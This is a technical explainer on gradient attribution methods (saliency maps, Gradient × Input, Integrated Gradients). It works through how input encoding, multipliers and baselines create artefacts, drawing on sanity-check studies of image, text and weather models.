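# How Input Structure Shapes Gradient Explanations, and How to Tell Model Behaviour from Method Artefacts

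## What gradient explanations compute and what counts as an artefact

A gradient explanation is a set of scores indicating which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Suppose a neural network reads a photograph and returns a score for the class "dog". Because the network is differentiable, we can calculate how fast the dog score would rise or fall if any one pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass (backpropagation, which is also used in training) gives this rate for every pixel, and the rates form a heat map of the photograph. The same calculation works for the words of a sentence, the letters of a DNA sequence or the cells of a weather grid. A set of such scores, one per input feature, is called an attribution map.

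People use these maps to debug models, to check whether a classifier relies on the wrong features, and to form scientific hypotheses. These uses assume that a pattern in the map comes from the model. It often does, but the map's values also depend on how the input is encoded, on the arithmetic of the explanation method, and on regularities in the training data. An artefact is a pattern that comes from the method or the encoding rather than from what the model computes.

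### Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

The model is a function f, and its input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is a list of d numbers. The output f(x) must be a single number. For a classifier it is usually the logit, the score of one class before the softmax step turns all the scores into probabilities. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows that a feature which raises every class's logit equally has a non-zero gradient on each logit but no effect on the probabilities. A map therefore depends on the chosen output as well as on the model and the input.

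The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives

g_i(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

and for a small change δ of the input, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ g_i(x) δ_i. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) already defined an explanation as the gradient of a class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to deep image classifiers and gave the result its other common name, the saliency map. They started from a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance, and treated the network as roughly linear in the neighbourhood of one image. Their maps show the absolute value of the gradient (for colour images, the largest of the three channels), which picks out the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so evidence for a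 class and evidence against it look alike.

Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, x_i · g_i(x). Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this as a first-order estimate of how much output would disappear if the input went to zero. The multiplication also makes maps look sharper, partly because it copies the input's pattern into them. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the input here as a filter that is independent of the model.

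Both quantities look only at the slope at x, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is Gradient × Input, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input:

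IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the factor in front, 2, gives a score of 1.

That the score equals the whole change in output is no accident. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the path. By the chain rule its derivative is Σ (x_i − x′_i) g_i, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

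Σ IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so a score of 0.4 means 0.4 units of output. In practice, software replaces the integral with a finite sum, typically of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, so the equality holds only approximately.

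Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. x₁ is the smaller number along the straight path from baseline to input, so IG attributes the entire increase to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. It gives each feature ½. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

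### A linear model worked by hand

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, all of this reduces to multiplication. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and input x = (1, 3, 4), the output is f(x) = 2 − 3 + 2 = 1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Value | 1 | 3 | 4 | |
| Input gradient | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient × Input | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
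| IG, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The gradient is the weight vector, whatever the input. IG with a zero baseline coincides with Gradient × Input, because the slope is the same everywhere on the path and averaging changes nothing. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1) the output at the baseline is 1.5, and the scores add up to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, as completeness requires. Feature 1 has the largest weight in the model and now scores zero, since its value equals its baseline. (Anyone checking this against Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, will find w/2 in their IG formula for a linear model. The ½ comes from a stray α inside the integral, and it would break completeness.)

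*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a smooth enough model, any method that is complete, is linear in the model and satisfies a sensitivity condition equals Gradient × Input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear. Real networks are not linear, so how far these methods diverge on a given network depends partly on how curved the network is around the input.

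### Sensitivity and contribution

The table contains two notions of importance. The gradient row gives sensitivity, which is how a small change in the feature would change the output. The rows below it give contribution, which is how much of the output the feature supplied compared with a baseline.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Sensitivity and contribution rank the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to predicted capital if it went into the second investment. The contributions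 are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the predicted $115,000 comes from the first.

Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution. This is confusing because most of the literature uses those terms differently. Nielsen and colleagues, for instance, call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the whole model, so the gradient, Gradient × Input and IG are all local.

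This difference accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between maps. If a saliency map is bright where an IG map is dark, the model may be very sensitive to a feature that sits at its baseline value, like feature 1 in the last row of the table.

### Where a pattern can come from

The obvious source of patterns in a gradient explanation is the function the model computes. If a network's dog score depends on the shape of the ears, the derivatives at the ear pixels will tend to be large.

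The encoding of the input also adds patterns to an explanation. A black pixel may enter the network as 0, −1 or another value produced by normalisation, and any method that multiplies by the input will treat these differently. The method's own operations add patterns too. In the min example, x₂ gets a score of 0 or ½ depending only on the rule for dividing the credit.

The training data affect the map less directly, through the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Given a group of correlated genes that all carry the same information, the Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest. A gradient map of the fitted model then shows a sharp contrast between genes that are about equally informative. This contrast is not an artefact in the sense above,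 because the model does ignore the dropped genes, but it would still mislead a biologist.

It is hard to tell these sources apart by looking at the maps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. The other approach is to change one component, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the pattern changes.

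### Two working criteria for an artefact

One test is to **change the model**: keep the input and the method, but compute the map again with a model that computes something else, usually the same network with random weights. If the pattern stays, it may not come from the model. This reasoning comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who point out that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't change its output, and that an invariance which conflicts with the task is grounds for rejecting the method. Their extreme case is an edge detector, which uses no model and so gives the same output for a photograph whatever the network. They found that output strikingly similar to some published kinds of saliency map.

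Even in a linear model, a feature with the value 0 gets a Gradient × Input score of 0 whatever its weight, so the blank spot in the map is not evidence about that weight.

The criterion is worded with "may" because two models can compute different things overall and still use the same feature. Two dog classifiers trained on different photographs might both rely on ears, and a bright patch at the ears would then be correct in both maps. Random weights make this less likely, but an untrained network still transforms images in ways that its architecture determines. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map that ignores the weights might still convey something about the architecture. A map that changes with the model is not necessarily correct either, since a method that returned random noise seeded by the weights would also give a new map for every model.

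A pattern depends on the encoding if it changes when we **re-encode the input**, adjust the model so that its behaviour stays the same, and compute the map again. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) do this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by adding a constant vector m to every input and subtracting w·m from the bias of each first-layer neuron with weights w. The shift cancels inside the first layer, so outputs and gradients are identical for every example. In the linear model above, if m = (−1, −1, −1), the input becomes (0, 2, 3) and the bias becomes 1.5. The output is still 1 and the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5), but Gradient × Input changes from (2, −3, 2) to (0, −2, 1.5), so feature 1 disappears from the map. Kindermans and colleagues found the same effect when they shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. The networks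 for the two encodings had the same accuracy (98.3%) and the same gradient maps, but different Gradient × Input maps.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods which fail this test are unreliable, and propose "input invariance" as a requirement. That seems slightly too strong. Zero means black in the first encoding of the digits and white in the second. Gradient × Input measures contribution relative to zero, so the two maps compare the digit with different references, and each may be valid for its own reference. The mistake is reading either map without knowing what zero means. IG makes the reference explicit, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that its scores stay the same when the input is shifted and stretched, if the baseline and the model go through the same change.

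A harder limit is that a network may really depend on its encoding. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, examined models that predict how well chemically modified siRNAs (short double strands of RNA that silence a gene) work. A preprocessing step set 44 of the 93 input columns to zero, which collapsed 165 chemically distinct conditions from a laboratory screen into 90 distinct inputs. No model using this encoding can give different predictions for two conditions that the encoding merges. A map that shows no difference between them is accurate, because the model's inability to distinguish them is part of its behaviour. The criterion covers only re-encodings that lose no information and that the model can absorb exactly. It does not apply here, because no adjustment of the weights could keep the model's behaviour fixed if the missing columns were restored and began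 to affect its predictions.

### Three claims a map might support

A pattern that passes both tests still supports a narrower conclusion than many users assume. Khodagholi and Yousefi distinguish three claims: that an explanation is faithful to the fixed model it comes from, that training constrained the dependence the explanation shows, and that the model's prediction agrees with a measured effect. They argue that a correct input derivative establishes only faithfulness.

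*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three ways of measuring faithfulness and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. Even so, it is clear what the plain gradient computes, which is the slope of the model at the given input.

The gradient map shows that slope whether or not training shaped it. If feature 3 of the linear model was 0 in every training example, the derivative of the training error with respect to w₃ is always 0, because it contains the factor x₃. The weight w₃ then keeps its random initial value, unless weight decay, which shrinks all weights, reduces it. The gradient map correctly shows 0.5, but that value came from the initialisation. The siRNA network had 8,192 such parameters, which served only four types of connection between molecular units that never occurred in training. When Khodagholi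 and Yousefi perturbed these parameters, every training prediction stayed identical to the last bit, but in one version of the network some predictions on new molecules changed, by at most 0.0033. The changes were tiny, but nothing in the training data had kept them small.

The same study shows more clearly how an explanation can fail to agree with the world. In the laboratory measurements, modifying both strands of an siRNA often had a different effect from the sum of the two separate modifications. These interaction effects had a standard deviation of about 0.22, but the network's predictions of them had a standard deviation of only 0.0016, so an explanation perfectly faithful to the network would show almost no interaction. A better model narrows such gaps but doesn't close them. A published predictor of RNA splicing reached a correlation of 0.80 with measured outcomes but only 0.46 with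 measured interactions.

Which claim matters depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey data, leaving out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which for linear models equals IG with the average person as baseline, gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version, which accounts for correlations in the data, gave it some of the credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model does use. The first version was much more useful for loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default. The second did better at recovering 40 causal genes among 1,000 in a simulated drug-response task. Gradient explanations, like the first version, describe the model rather than the correlations in the data.

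Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful map of a model does not amount to a map of the phenomenon, however accurate the model becomes. Checking a model's accuracy compares its predictions with outcomes, and checking an explanation's faithfulness compares it with the model. Neither check involves the mechanism of the phenomenon, so a model that reaches the right outcomes by a different mechanism would pass both. On their account, a map can still suggest a hypothesis, provided that existing theory, evidence from systems whose workings are already known, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself gives independent reason to take that hypothesis seriously.

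## How multiplying by the input copies its pattern into the map

Gradient × Input multiplies the network's slope for each feature by the feature's value, and IG multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline. This input multiplier is the same for every model. The score is zero wherever the multiplier is zero, and a large multiplier produces a large score even from a meaningless slope. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a black-white edge in a picture can put an edge into the map even if the gradient has none there.

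### Two unrelated models and one drawing

Suppose 20% of a drawing's pixels are ink, with the value 1, and the rest are background, with the value 0. At each pixel, two models' gradients, u_i and v_i, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their Gradient × Input maps are x_i·u_i and x_i·v_i. Both maps are blank on the background and random on the ink, so both show the drawing even though the gradients are unrelated.

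How similar are they? Many papers compare absolute values, and for those we can work out the ordinary (Pearson) correlation exactly. Let p = 0.2 be the share of ink and m = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 the average size of a standard normal number. Over the whole image:

- the mean of each absolute map is pm;
- the mean of their product is pm², because x² = x when x is 0 or 1;
- the covariance is therefore pm² − p²m² = p(1 − p)m²;
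- the variance of each map is p − p²m².

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation = (1 − p)m² / (1 − pm²) = (0.8 × 0.637) / (1 − 0.127) ≈ 0.58

If we keep the signs, the average of u_i·v_i is zero and so is the correlation. The plain gradients are also uncorrelated, with or without signs. Each absolute map is a noisy copy of the drawing, so it correlates more strongly with the drawing (0.76, the square root of 0.58) than with the other map.

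Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank, is even higher. The background pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the ink pixels fill the top fifth of both. The order of the ink pixels within that fifth is random, but this hardly lowers the correlation.

| Similarity between the two models' maps | Gradient × Input | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson or rank correlation, signed | 0 | 0 |
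| Pearson correlation, absolute values | 0.58 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | 0.98 | 0 |
| Either correlation, absolute values, ink pixels only | 0 | 0 |

The same pair of maps can therefore look unrelated or almost identical, depending on the measure.

The algebra carries over to any multiplier that is independent of the gradients. If c is the standard deviation of the multiplier's size divided by its mean, the Pearson correlation of the absolute maps is

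(2/π)c² / (1 + c² − 2/π)

The drawing has c = 2, which again gives a correlation of 0.58. A photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of half its mean has c = 0.5, and the correlation is only 0.26. An input with the same magnitude at every pixel adds no pattern to the map. This fits an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues multiplied fixed images by pairs of random vectors and found that the input's structure dominated the product, especially for sparse images. The figure for photographs probably understates the pattern a viewer sees, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels, and the average of |x_i·u_i| over a small patch is close to 0.8 times the patch's brightness.

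### A dispute about zeros and signs

Researchers have argued over these choices. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of IG, replied in a short paper, *A Note about*. They examined IG on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and attributed the high similarity to taking absolute values and counting pixels that could only score zero.

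Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, IG gives all those pixels a score of zero whatever the network computes, and the rank correlation between the absolute maps from before and after randomising the network was nearly 1. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 as they randomised the network. When they took absolute values but counted only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply and levelled off at about 0.4.

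The similarity did not reach zero because the digits have grey edges, so the multiplier still varies among the non-black pixels and both maps share that variation. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors and measured a similarity of 0.424 on the same pixels, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437. The remaining similarity was therefore roughly what the multiplier produces without a network.

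Sundararajan and Taly's correction of the numbers is convincing, but someone looking at the absolute map of a random network still sees a digit. They propose showing positive and negative scores separately, so that viewers can see strokes of an "8" flip sign as the network is randomised, and they agree that the display of attributions needs more work. They also say that their reply only shows that this evidence against IG fails, not that IG is trustworthy.

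### Removing the multiplier: Kokhlikyan and colleagues

Computing the same map with and without the multiplier measures its effect directly. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) does this for IG. Without the factor x − x′, IG is the gradient averaged along the path. The paper calls this version "local" and the usual one "global", following Ancona and colleagues.

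Their image model was Inception, a convolutional network. They replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. From the third layer on, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while those with it still showed the picture. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows. The SSIM without the multiplier was almost half the SSIM with it. But the rank correlation fell close to zero for both versions as soon as they randomised the last layer, and stayed there.

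The drawing shows why the two measures disagree. The two maps' signed scores on the ink are unrelated, so the rank correlation is zero. But SSIM is 1, its maximum, in any window where both maps are blank, and a shared multiplier makes both maps blank in the same places.

About half of the similarity remained after the multiplier was removed, so something else contributed to it. The remainder is unlikely to be a baseline score that SSIM gives even to unrelated images, because Adebayo and colleagues found an average SSIM of about 0.0003 when they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. Removing the multiplier does not show what the other source was.

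Kokhlikyan and colleagues also trained a model on MNIST with randomly permuted labels. IG maps with the multiplier still carried the pattern of the digit, and maps without it carried almost none. Two further measures were less helpful:

- **Max-sensitivity** is the largest change in a map under a tiny change of the input. It barely moved when they randomised the whole Inception network, from 0.29 to 0.32 with the multiplier and from 0.26 to 0.30 without.
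- **Infidelity** is the error made when one uses the map to predict how the output responds to a perturbation. It rose by several orders of magnitude for both versions. They put this down to random networks being less smooth, and the two versions used perturbations of very different sizes, so the figures cannot isolate the multiplier.

For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. IG gives each number a score, but nobody can interpret the numbers one at a time, so they added up the scores to get one per token. This time both versions of IG reacted to randomisation. With and without the multiplier, the median cosine similarity between the original map and the new one was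 close to zero. They attribute this to embeddings lacking the strong spatial structure of images, and to positive and negative scores cancelling in the sum.

If the gradients are random, the summed score of a token is a random number whose typical size is the length of the token's multiplier vector. The sum does not preserve the pattern inside the vector. These lengths vary much less than pixels do, partly because of the normalisation layers in transformers. If they vary by a fifth around their mean, then c = 0.2 and the formula above gives a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the drawing.

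This argument supports their conclusion better than their measurements do. They compared images using SSIM and text using cosine similarity, which accounts for signs. Two unrelated signed maps have a cosine similarity of about zero even for images, so a value near zero for text doesn't show that the summation removed anything. Comparing absolute token scores would have been a fairer test.

The samples were also small. The main results come from one image and one sentence, with ten random re-initialisations per layer, and the appendix averages over ten examples for each kind of data. The averages showed the same trend as the single cases, but the "roughly half" figure comes from one network and a handful of images.

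Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplier to see how much structure it contributes. The comparison takes little extra computation, because IG already computes the average gradient before applying the multiplier. If an outline disappears without the multiplier, it is not evidence that the network uses the shape. But removing the multiplier also changes what the map measures, from contribution to sensitivity, so the two maps can differ without either being wrong.

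### The defence of the multiplier

Ancona and colleagues accept that multiplication may sharpen maps for superficial reasons, but argue that its more basic purpose is to turn a sensitivity into a contribution, as in their investment example. Smilkov and colleagues defend multiplication the same way.

Completeness depends on the multiplier too, since the gradients of a linear model on their own add up to the sum of the weights, whatever the input. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, prove that Gradient × Input is also complete for a network built from ReLUs without bias terms. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number λ multiplies the output by λ, so f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

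Σ x_i · g_i(x) = f(x)

Although ordinary networks have biases, Gupta and Arora found that the sum of the scores still rose roughly in line with the output across classes for one randomly chosen image on VGG-19. They have no theory for why this happens.

Multiplying by the input is harder to defend when a feature that matters has the value zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black pixels have the value 0, Gradient × Input will never highlight the ball.

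A small model shows what goes wrong. Let the score be the average brightness of the background minus the average brightness of the ball region. For a black ball on white, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. Brightening the ball would lower the score, so the gradient there is negative, and the plain gradient map shows that the ball matters. The contributions depend on the baseline:

| | Background, total | Ball, total | Output minus baseline output |
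|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, or IG with a black baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IG with a white baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows satisfy completeness, but they give all the credit to opposite parts of the picture. Each is correct for its own baseline. To get the picture from a black image, only the background has to change, and from a white image, only the ball does. The defence therefore holds for what the scores measure, provided the baseline is sensible. It fails if a user takes a blank region to mean that the model ignores it. The black baseline leaves the ball blank, yet the network's output in this example would drop from 1 to 0 if the ball turned white.

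The same thing happens with a real network. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos described by three equations in x, y and z. The system's state circles in one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the centre, where x and y are close to zero, a tiny change determines which lobe comes next. The network's gradients peaked there, with y the most important variable. Gradient × Input assigned x and y little importance there because their values were near zero.

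Higgs and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in itself. If zero stands for the average state, a variable near its average has contributed little to a departure from the average forecast. But in the system's raw coordinates, zero is a state the system never visits, so comparing against it has little meaning. In either case, the multiplied map would mislead a forecaster who wants to know which measurement needs the most care. Over 500 states, signed gradient maps were almost uncorrelated with the maps of Gradient × Input and related methods (−0.08 to 0.02), though the correlation reached 0.35 with absolute values.

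### Making the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora keep the multiplier and try to filter out the pattern it brings in. They noticed that Gradient × Input maps of a handwritten 3 show the 3 whichever class is being explained, because every class shares the same multiplier. Their method, Competitive Gradient × Input, computes a map for every class. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen class only if that score is positive and higher than its score for every other class, or negative and lower than its score for every other class. The method sets all other pixels to zero. Completeness makes this comparison reasonable because it lets us treat each score as a vote of a certain size for a class.

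In a random network no class has an advantage, so competition between classes blanks most pixels. Gupta and Arora give the chance that a pixel is blanked as 1 − 1/k for k classes. Under their own rule it is closer to 1 − 2/k, because a class can keep a pixel by having either the highest or the lowest score there. The map is nearly empty either way. In the drawing example, with independent gradients for each class, competition among ten classes lowers the correlation between the two unrelated models' absolute maps from 0.58 to about 0.14. With 1,000 classes, the correlation is below 0.01.

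The map of a trained network survives partly because, by completeness, the gradient of a class with a high score must line up with the input to some extent. Gupta and Arora scaled both vectors to length 1 and found an inner product of 0.1 to 0.2 for the chosen class, where two unrelated vectors of 10,000 numbers would give about 0.01. The chosen class also scored perhaps two to four times as high as the others, so it wins more of the pixels it relies on. If each class concentrates its score on a fifth of the pixels, two classes would compete on only about 4% of them.

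In tests on VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird went almost blank once any layer had random weights, while ordinary Gradient × Input still showed the bird. On a network trained with permuted digit labels, competition removed the otherwise visible outline of a 3. When Gupta and Arora added competition to layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that passes shares of the output backwards through the network, it removed much but not all of the bird. They present these results as pictures, without similarity scores.

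The correction can delete pixels that contributed to the class score. Suppose a patch of fur adds 0.9 to the score for "husky" and 1.0 to the score for "malamute". Competition deletes the patch from the husky map. The resulting map shows what favours a class over all its rivals, which is useful but narrower than what the class score depends on, and the map's scores no longer add up to the output. Gupta and Arora also did not check whether the deleted pixels were unimportant. Competition does not help with the black ball either, since zero times any gradient is zero for every class, and it cannot work for a model with a single output.

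### Measurements from 2026

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internal workings of language models rediscovered Gradient × Input under the name "attribution patching". There the multiplier is the difference between a component's activations on two inputs, and the method equals IG with a single step. The formula for unrelated models also applies here, so if the activations of a few components differ greatly between the two inputs, those components will tend to get large absolute scores even from random gradients.

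The most detailed recent measurements come from weather forecasting, where the output is a quantity such as temperature and no classes compete. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) compared IG and Gradient × Input maps with the input itself. Their model forecasts the weather six hours ahead from 166 global fields, each containing one variable at one time step, with about 4.8 million numbers in total. In each field, zero represents the average. They avoided rank correlation for the maps because a forecast for one place depends mostly on its surroundings, and the many near-zero scores elsewhere would have inflated the correlation, as the black pixels did for MNIST.

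The maps had almost no correlation with the spatial pattern of the input. But when Lucatelli and colleagues ranked the fields by the sum of their absolute scores, the ranking partly followed the size of the input values. The multiplier alone would produce both results, because signed scores from random gradients don't correlate with the input, but their absolute sums are proportional to the sums of the absolute input values.

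To separate the two explanations, Lucatelli and colleagues replaced one field at a time with its average and recorded how much the forecast changed. These changes were closer to the IG ranking than to the ranking by input size, both for 50 random forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors. So the multiplier influences the ranking, but the model's slopes also add information. Gradient × Input also did well in this test.

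Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, report an apparent counterexample. They randomised all the weights of Aurora, a large weather model, for three forecasts with five random seeds each. In all 15 runs the IG map became nearly constant, with about 0.00006 of the original map's energy, a measure of its overall magnitude. Plain gradients, which have no multiplier, also shrank, to about 0.0007 of their original energy. The collapse therefore comes from the slopes, because this network with random weights hardly responds to its input.

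This shows that the size of the scores depends on the trained weights. The faint scores that remain may still have the multiplier's pattern, but Koprolin and colleagues give no correlation for the collapsed IG maps. Their baseline is a blurred copy of the weather data, so the multiplier is the fine detail that blurring removes, such as sharp fronts. Similarly, Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the IG scores on MNIST approached zero as they randomised the network. The digit stayed visible because the plotting step rescaled every map to the full range from black to white.

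## Units, offsets and baselines

The input multiplier depends on how we choose to write the input as numbers. A weather station can record temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a network can make the same forecast from either if we adjust its first layer. The explanation may still change, in a way that depends on the method.

### Rescaling and shifting a feature

Suppose we replace each feature x_i by z_i = a_i·x_i + b_i, where a_i changes the unit and b_i moves the zero. A first-layer neuron that used to compute Σ w_i x_i + c gives the same result if we divide each weight w_i by a_i and subtract Σ w_i b_i/a_i from the bias. The rest of the network stays as it was, so the new model f̃ has the same output for every example. By the chain rule,

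∂f̃/∂z_i = g_i(x) / a_i

and Gradient × Input becomes

z_i · ∂f̃/∂z_i = x_i · g_i(x) + (b_i/a_i) · g_i(x)

Changing only the unit (b_i = 0) divides the gradient by a_i but doesn't change Gradient × Input. Changing only the offset (a_i = 1) adds b_i·g_i to Gradient × Input but doesn't change the gradient. IG stays the same in both cases, provided we convert the baseline too. The difference z_i − z′_i equals a_i(x_i − x′_i), so b_i drops out, and the average gradient is divided by a_i, which cancels the remaining a_i.

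Suppose a linear model scores the comfort of a day as 0.9 × temperature − 1.8 × wind speed, with temperature in degrees Celsius and wind speed in metres per second. A day at 20 °C with a 5 m/s wind scores 18 − 9 = 9.

| | Celsius and m/s | Fahrenheit and km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Input (temperature, wind) | (20, 5) | (68, 18) |
| Weights, which are also the gradient | (0.9, −1.8) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Bias | 0 | −16 |
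| Output | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient × Input | (18, −9) | (34, −9) |
| IG, baseline 0 °C and no wind | (18, −9) | (18, −9) |

The gradient for wind is twice as large as the gradient for temperature in the first column and the same size in the second. Both results are correct, because a metre per second is a bigger step than a kilometre per hour. Ranking features by their gradients therefore requires a common unit. One option is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the gradient gives the change in output per standard deviation. The choice of units hardly matters within a photograph, where all pixels share the same one, but it can reverse the ranking in a table that mixes ages with incomes.

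Gradient × Input gives temperature almost twice the credit in Fahrenheit because its implicit baseline is 0 °F, or about −18 °C, and the temperature contributes more when compared with a colder day. In both columns, the scores correctly add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, which is 9 − 0 = 9 in Celsius and 9 − (−16) = 25 in Fahrenheit.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the last row of the table into an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which a feature's zero point and unit should not affect its attribution, as long as the input and baseline go through the same conversion. Their proofs use the axiom to shift every feature by its baseline value, so that the baseline becomes the zero vector. Conversely, choosing what zero means in a dataset also chooses a baseline for Gradient × Input.

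The derivation covers only a finished network adjusted to the new units, but in practice people often convert the data and train again. Units affect training. Under plain gradient descent, a first-layer weight learns a_i² times as fast after the conversion, so a unit that makes the numbers ten times larger speeds up learning for that weight a hundredfold. If two separately trained networks give different maps, the networks themselves may differ.

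The other limit is that the conversion must be a straight-line one. If we replace a positive feature by its logarithm u_i = ln x_i, the gradient becomes ∂f/∂u_i = x_i·g_i, which is Gradient × Input in the original units. IG also changes, because a straight path in logarithms is curved in the original units. For f = x₁·x₂, with a baseline of (1, 1) and an input of (4, 2), the output rises by 7. IG attributes 4.5 of this to x₁ and 2.5 to x₂ in the original units, but about 4.67 and 2.33 in logarithms.

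### Shifts that draw a pattern

In the digit experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, the results for IG matched the algebra. With the zero vector as baseline, IG produced different maps for the two encodings, as Gradient × Input did. The maps were identical when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which represents black in both encodings.

Kindermans and colleagues then made the black baseline fail too. Instead of adding the same number to every pixel, they added a checkerboard image m to every input and corrected the biases. A uniform baseline k in the new encoding corresponds to k − m in the old one, so IG was now comparing each digit with a negative checkerboard, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. They count this as a failure of every IG baseline they tried, but adding the same checkerboard to the black baseline would have left the map unchanged.

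They also worked backwards from a chosen map s to the shift m that makes Gradient × Input produce it for one image. Solving g·(x + m) = s gives m = s/g − x at each pixel. They used a hand-drawn cat for s and limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient × Input and both versions of IG then showed a cat, although the network classified the digits exactly as before. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it derives its reference from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the inputs.

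Normalising the data would also have removed the cat, because subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset removes any picture added to every image. It also makes the average image the new zero, which amounts to choosing a mean baseline. Kindermans and colleagues note that anyone would spot a cat in the map of a digit, but that a similar distortion in an audio or language model could go unnoticed.

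### What each baseline assumes

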